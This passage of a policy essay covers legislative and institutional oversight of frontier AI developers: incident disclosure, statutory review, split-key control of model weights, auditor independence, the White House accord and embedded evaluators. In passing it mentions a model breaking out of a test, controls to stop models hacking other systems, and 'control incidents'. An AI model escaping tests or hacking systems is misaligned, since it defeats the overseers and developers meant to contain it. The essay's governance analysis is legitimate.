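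A revenue threshold is easy to check, but it misses well-funded companies that have no product. Safe Superintelligence, for example, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without releasing one. A stronger rule would require any developer to tell a congressional committee when its staff began using a model more capable than those on sale, how the model performed in tests, and which agencies had access to it. This requirement would have to depend on test results, because otherwise a company could avoid it by calling a new model an update.

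Companies reply that disclosure would help adversaries, but a committee can learn that a model broke out of a test without receiving the model's weights or instructions for repeating the attack. It can also publish the number of incidents while keeping the details secret. There are good reasons to limit what a report contains and who can read it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information about its safety work would be useful to malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. The Congressional Research Service adds that hackers might target sensitive model details stored on federal systems.

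Hoefer raises a different problem. An honest report also gives a plaintiff or prosecutor evidence of what the company knew and when. Aviation has had a system to address this problem since 1976. Pilots report their mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. For AI, the Trump administration has instead asked Emil Michael to design the system laboratories will use to report incidents. Michael wrote the Pentagon's risk memo on Anthropic, so a laboratory might hesitate to report its failures to him.

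### Putting model review into law

The government reviews unreleased models under a framework that it refuses to publish. A statute could set the threshold for review, the deadline, the grounds for holding a model back and the right to appeal, and legislators would have to vote on all of these. But they would be writing the statute without knowing how the current review works. Partly for this reason, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the White House for the framework in September.

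The broadest proposal was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft released on 4 June by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would have required audits of the leading laboratories twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that it would also have established the Commerce Department's testing centre in law and given it $100 million a year, ten times its present budget. But the centre's guidelines would still have been voluntary.

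The two legislators then split the draft into separate bills, and the safety rules became the FRONTIER Act in July. None of the bills had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that after the election Trahan began rewriting the FRONTIER Act and was considering going ahead without Obernolte. Her version would add disclosure and audits for AI that helps build its successors.

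The June draft would also have stopped states, for three years, from regulating how developers build models. This would have weakened democratic control unless the federal duties were at least as strong as the state rules, because a state can act when the president does not want to. Trahan's new version would override only weaker state laws.

A proposal being discussed by senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar would give the government more power over AI developers. The commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable care and send government auditors to test its products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Trump suggested that he would not sign such a law because he thinks existing powers are enough. The proposal also concerns what companies may release, but to authorise the executive's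 own conduct, Congress would have to say what agencies may do with models, including any borrowed for testing.

Any such powers should expire after a few years. Either chamber could then end them by refusing to renew them, without having to overcome a veto. The expiry clause has to be strict, or the powers could outlast the law, as Section 702 surveillance did. But expiry dates make it harder for companies to plan, and party leaders can attach a renewal to a bill that members are afraid to reject.

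### Who could refuse

Congress cannot give itself a veto over each use of a model. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can cancel an executive decision only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. For large arms sales, Congress therefore relies on delay. The president notifies it and usually waits 15 or 30 days, during which legislators can pass a resolution against the sale. In 2019 they passed three such resolutions, mainly against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and President Trump vetoed them all. A similar waiting period for high-risk uses of AI would still let legislators question officials and threaten their budgets before anything irreversible happened.

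Legislators would need help to use that time well. They largely don't understand AI, as critics often point out, but they can hire people who do. Fifty specialists at $300,000 each, including overheads, would cost $15 million a year, less than a sixth of what the June draft offered the Commerce Department's testers. The specialists would need security clearances, direct access to the models and admission to briefings that now exclude staff. The executive could obstruct them by processing their clearances slowly, so the law would need to set a deadline. More than two dozen House members formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation in November, but it cannot issue subpoenas.

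Judges could refuse some uses too. Under the Senate's plan, a company could go to court if the government blocked its model, but nobody would argue in court against an agency that wanted to use a model to analyze Americans' messages. Congress could require a judge's approval for such uses and appoint a security-cleared advocate to argue against the agency. The FISA Court's outside advisers already do something similar, but they cannot appeal on their own, and the new advocate should be able to. In an emergency, the agency could start before getting approval but would have to stop if the judge refused.

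Another safeguard is to require several people's consent. No officer can launch an American land-based missile alone, although the president alone can order the launch. A method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 can enforce a similar rule for model weights. The developer could encrypt the weights and divide the key among five people, so that any three can rebuild it together but any two learn nothing about it.

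If each holder independently had a 10 per cent chance of approving an abusive request, the chance that at least three of the five would approve it would be about 0.9 per cent. If the president chose all five, their decisions would not be independent, and the risk could be almost as high as with one person. The holders should therefore come from different institutions, such as the company, an agency and a court. The rule might delay a legitimate request if three holders were unavailable.

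A split key protects weights only while they are in storage. Once a model is running, anyone with access can give it instructions, so the system would also have to require separate approvals before carrying out a high-risk task. An agency could evade both rules by keeping an unencrypted copy. Inspectors would have to look for such copies and be protected from dismissal.

### Audits, fines and large companies

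To punish a company fairly, a government needs evidence from someone other than the company. Illinois's law provides for independent audits, and the FRONTIER Act would have outside organisations review developers. Financial auditing shows how these reviews can fail. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned more from consulting for the energy company Enron than from auditing it, and it approved accounts that concealed Enron's debts. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from most consulting for the companies they audit and created a public board to inspect them. It also made executives personally certify their companies' accounts, with up to 20 years in prison for wilfully certifying false ones. A law on frontier AI could copy all these rules.

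The fines for breaking AI laws are small so far. California can seek up to $1 million for a violation, and New York up to $3 million for a repeated one. InternetUA's *У США хочуть зобов’язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої* (2026) puts the maximum under the AI Incident Reporting Act at $2 million. Anthropic raised about 40,000 times that amount when it listed its shares, so a fine that size would deter it mainly through bad publicity. A fine based on turnover, like the European Union's, would be a stronger deterrent. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes another approach, a House Democrat's draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

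None of these penalties would apply to officials. Congress could forbid spending on any use of AI that lacked the required approval. The Antideficiency Act already makes it a crime to knowingly spend money that Congress has not appropriated, but no one seems ever to have been convicted under it.

Critics also argue that regulation entrenches large companies, which can afford more lawyers and auditors than start-ups. This is a good argument against applying every duty to every developer. The FRONTIER Act would vary its requirements with a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). California applies its heaviest duties only to the richest companies. Large companies can also gain from having no law, because they can then write the standards themselves.

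### The White House accord

Six large companies began to do this on 29 September, when their leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The one-page accord asks each company training and deploying frontier models to have:

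- internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, and stop them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The reports therefore go to directors, many of whom owe their seats to founders. The accord gives Congress no right to see the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also does not appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method. The companies can therefore decide how strict their audits will be.

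Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it directly. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) suggests that regulators might treat a broken promise as a deceptive practice or, if the company is listed, as a misleading statement to investors. Courts and insurers might also come to regard the four layers as normal care, even for companies that did not sign.

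Jay Clayton's Super Intelligence Force is responsible for following up the accord, but it has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026), *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. At its first meeting, on 15 October, the force set itself a term of 120 days and created a working group on the accord under Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. The members discussed no new laws or rules.

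The voluntary guidance on control incidents came out the next day. In November the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate AI cases, and National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* says its practical effect is not yet clear. By early December the government had apparently not published anything on whether the six companies had kept their promises.

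### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Some companies have at least begun to accept outside scrutiny. In September Amodei promised "embedded evaluators", outside experts with access like an employee's, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research, which does such work, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

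Anthropic gives METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, stronger rights than its other outside evaluators. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customers' data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions, but METR can object to them in public. Evaluators at the lowest level need permission to publish.

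On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the arrangement gives them less access than Altman had promised.

The companies choose their own evaluators and can decline to renew an agreement. Accenture, one of Anthropic's evaluators, also runs a joint business group with the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that several evaluators signed an open letter against such ties. METR's right to publish helps voters, who can read its findings, but no evaluator has a legal duty to tell Congress anything. Congress could require evaluators to send their unredacted findings to a committee with cleared staff. It could also have a public body assign the evaluators and pay them from a levy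 on developers.
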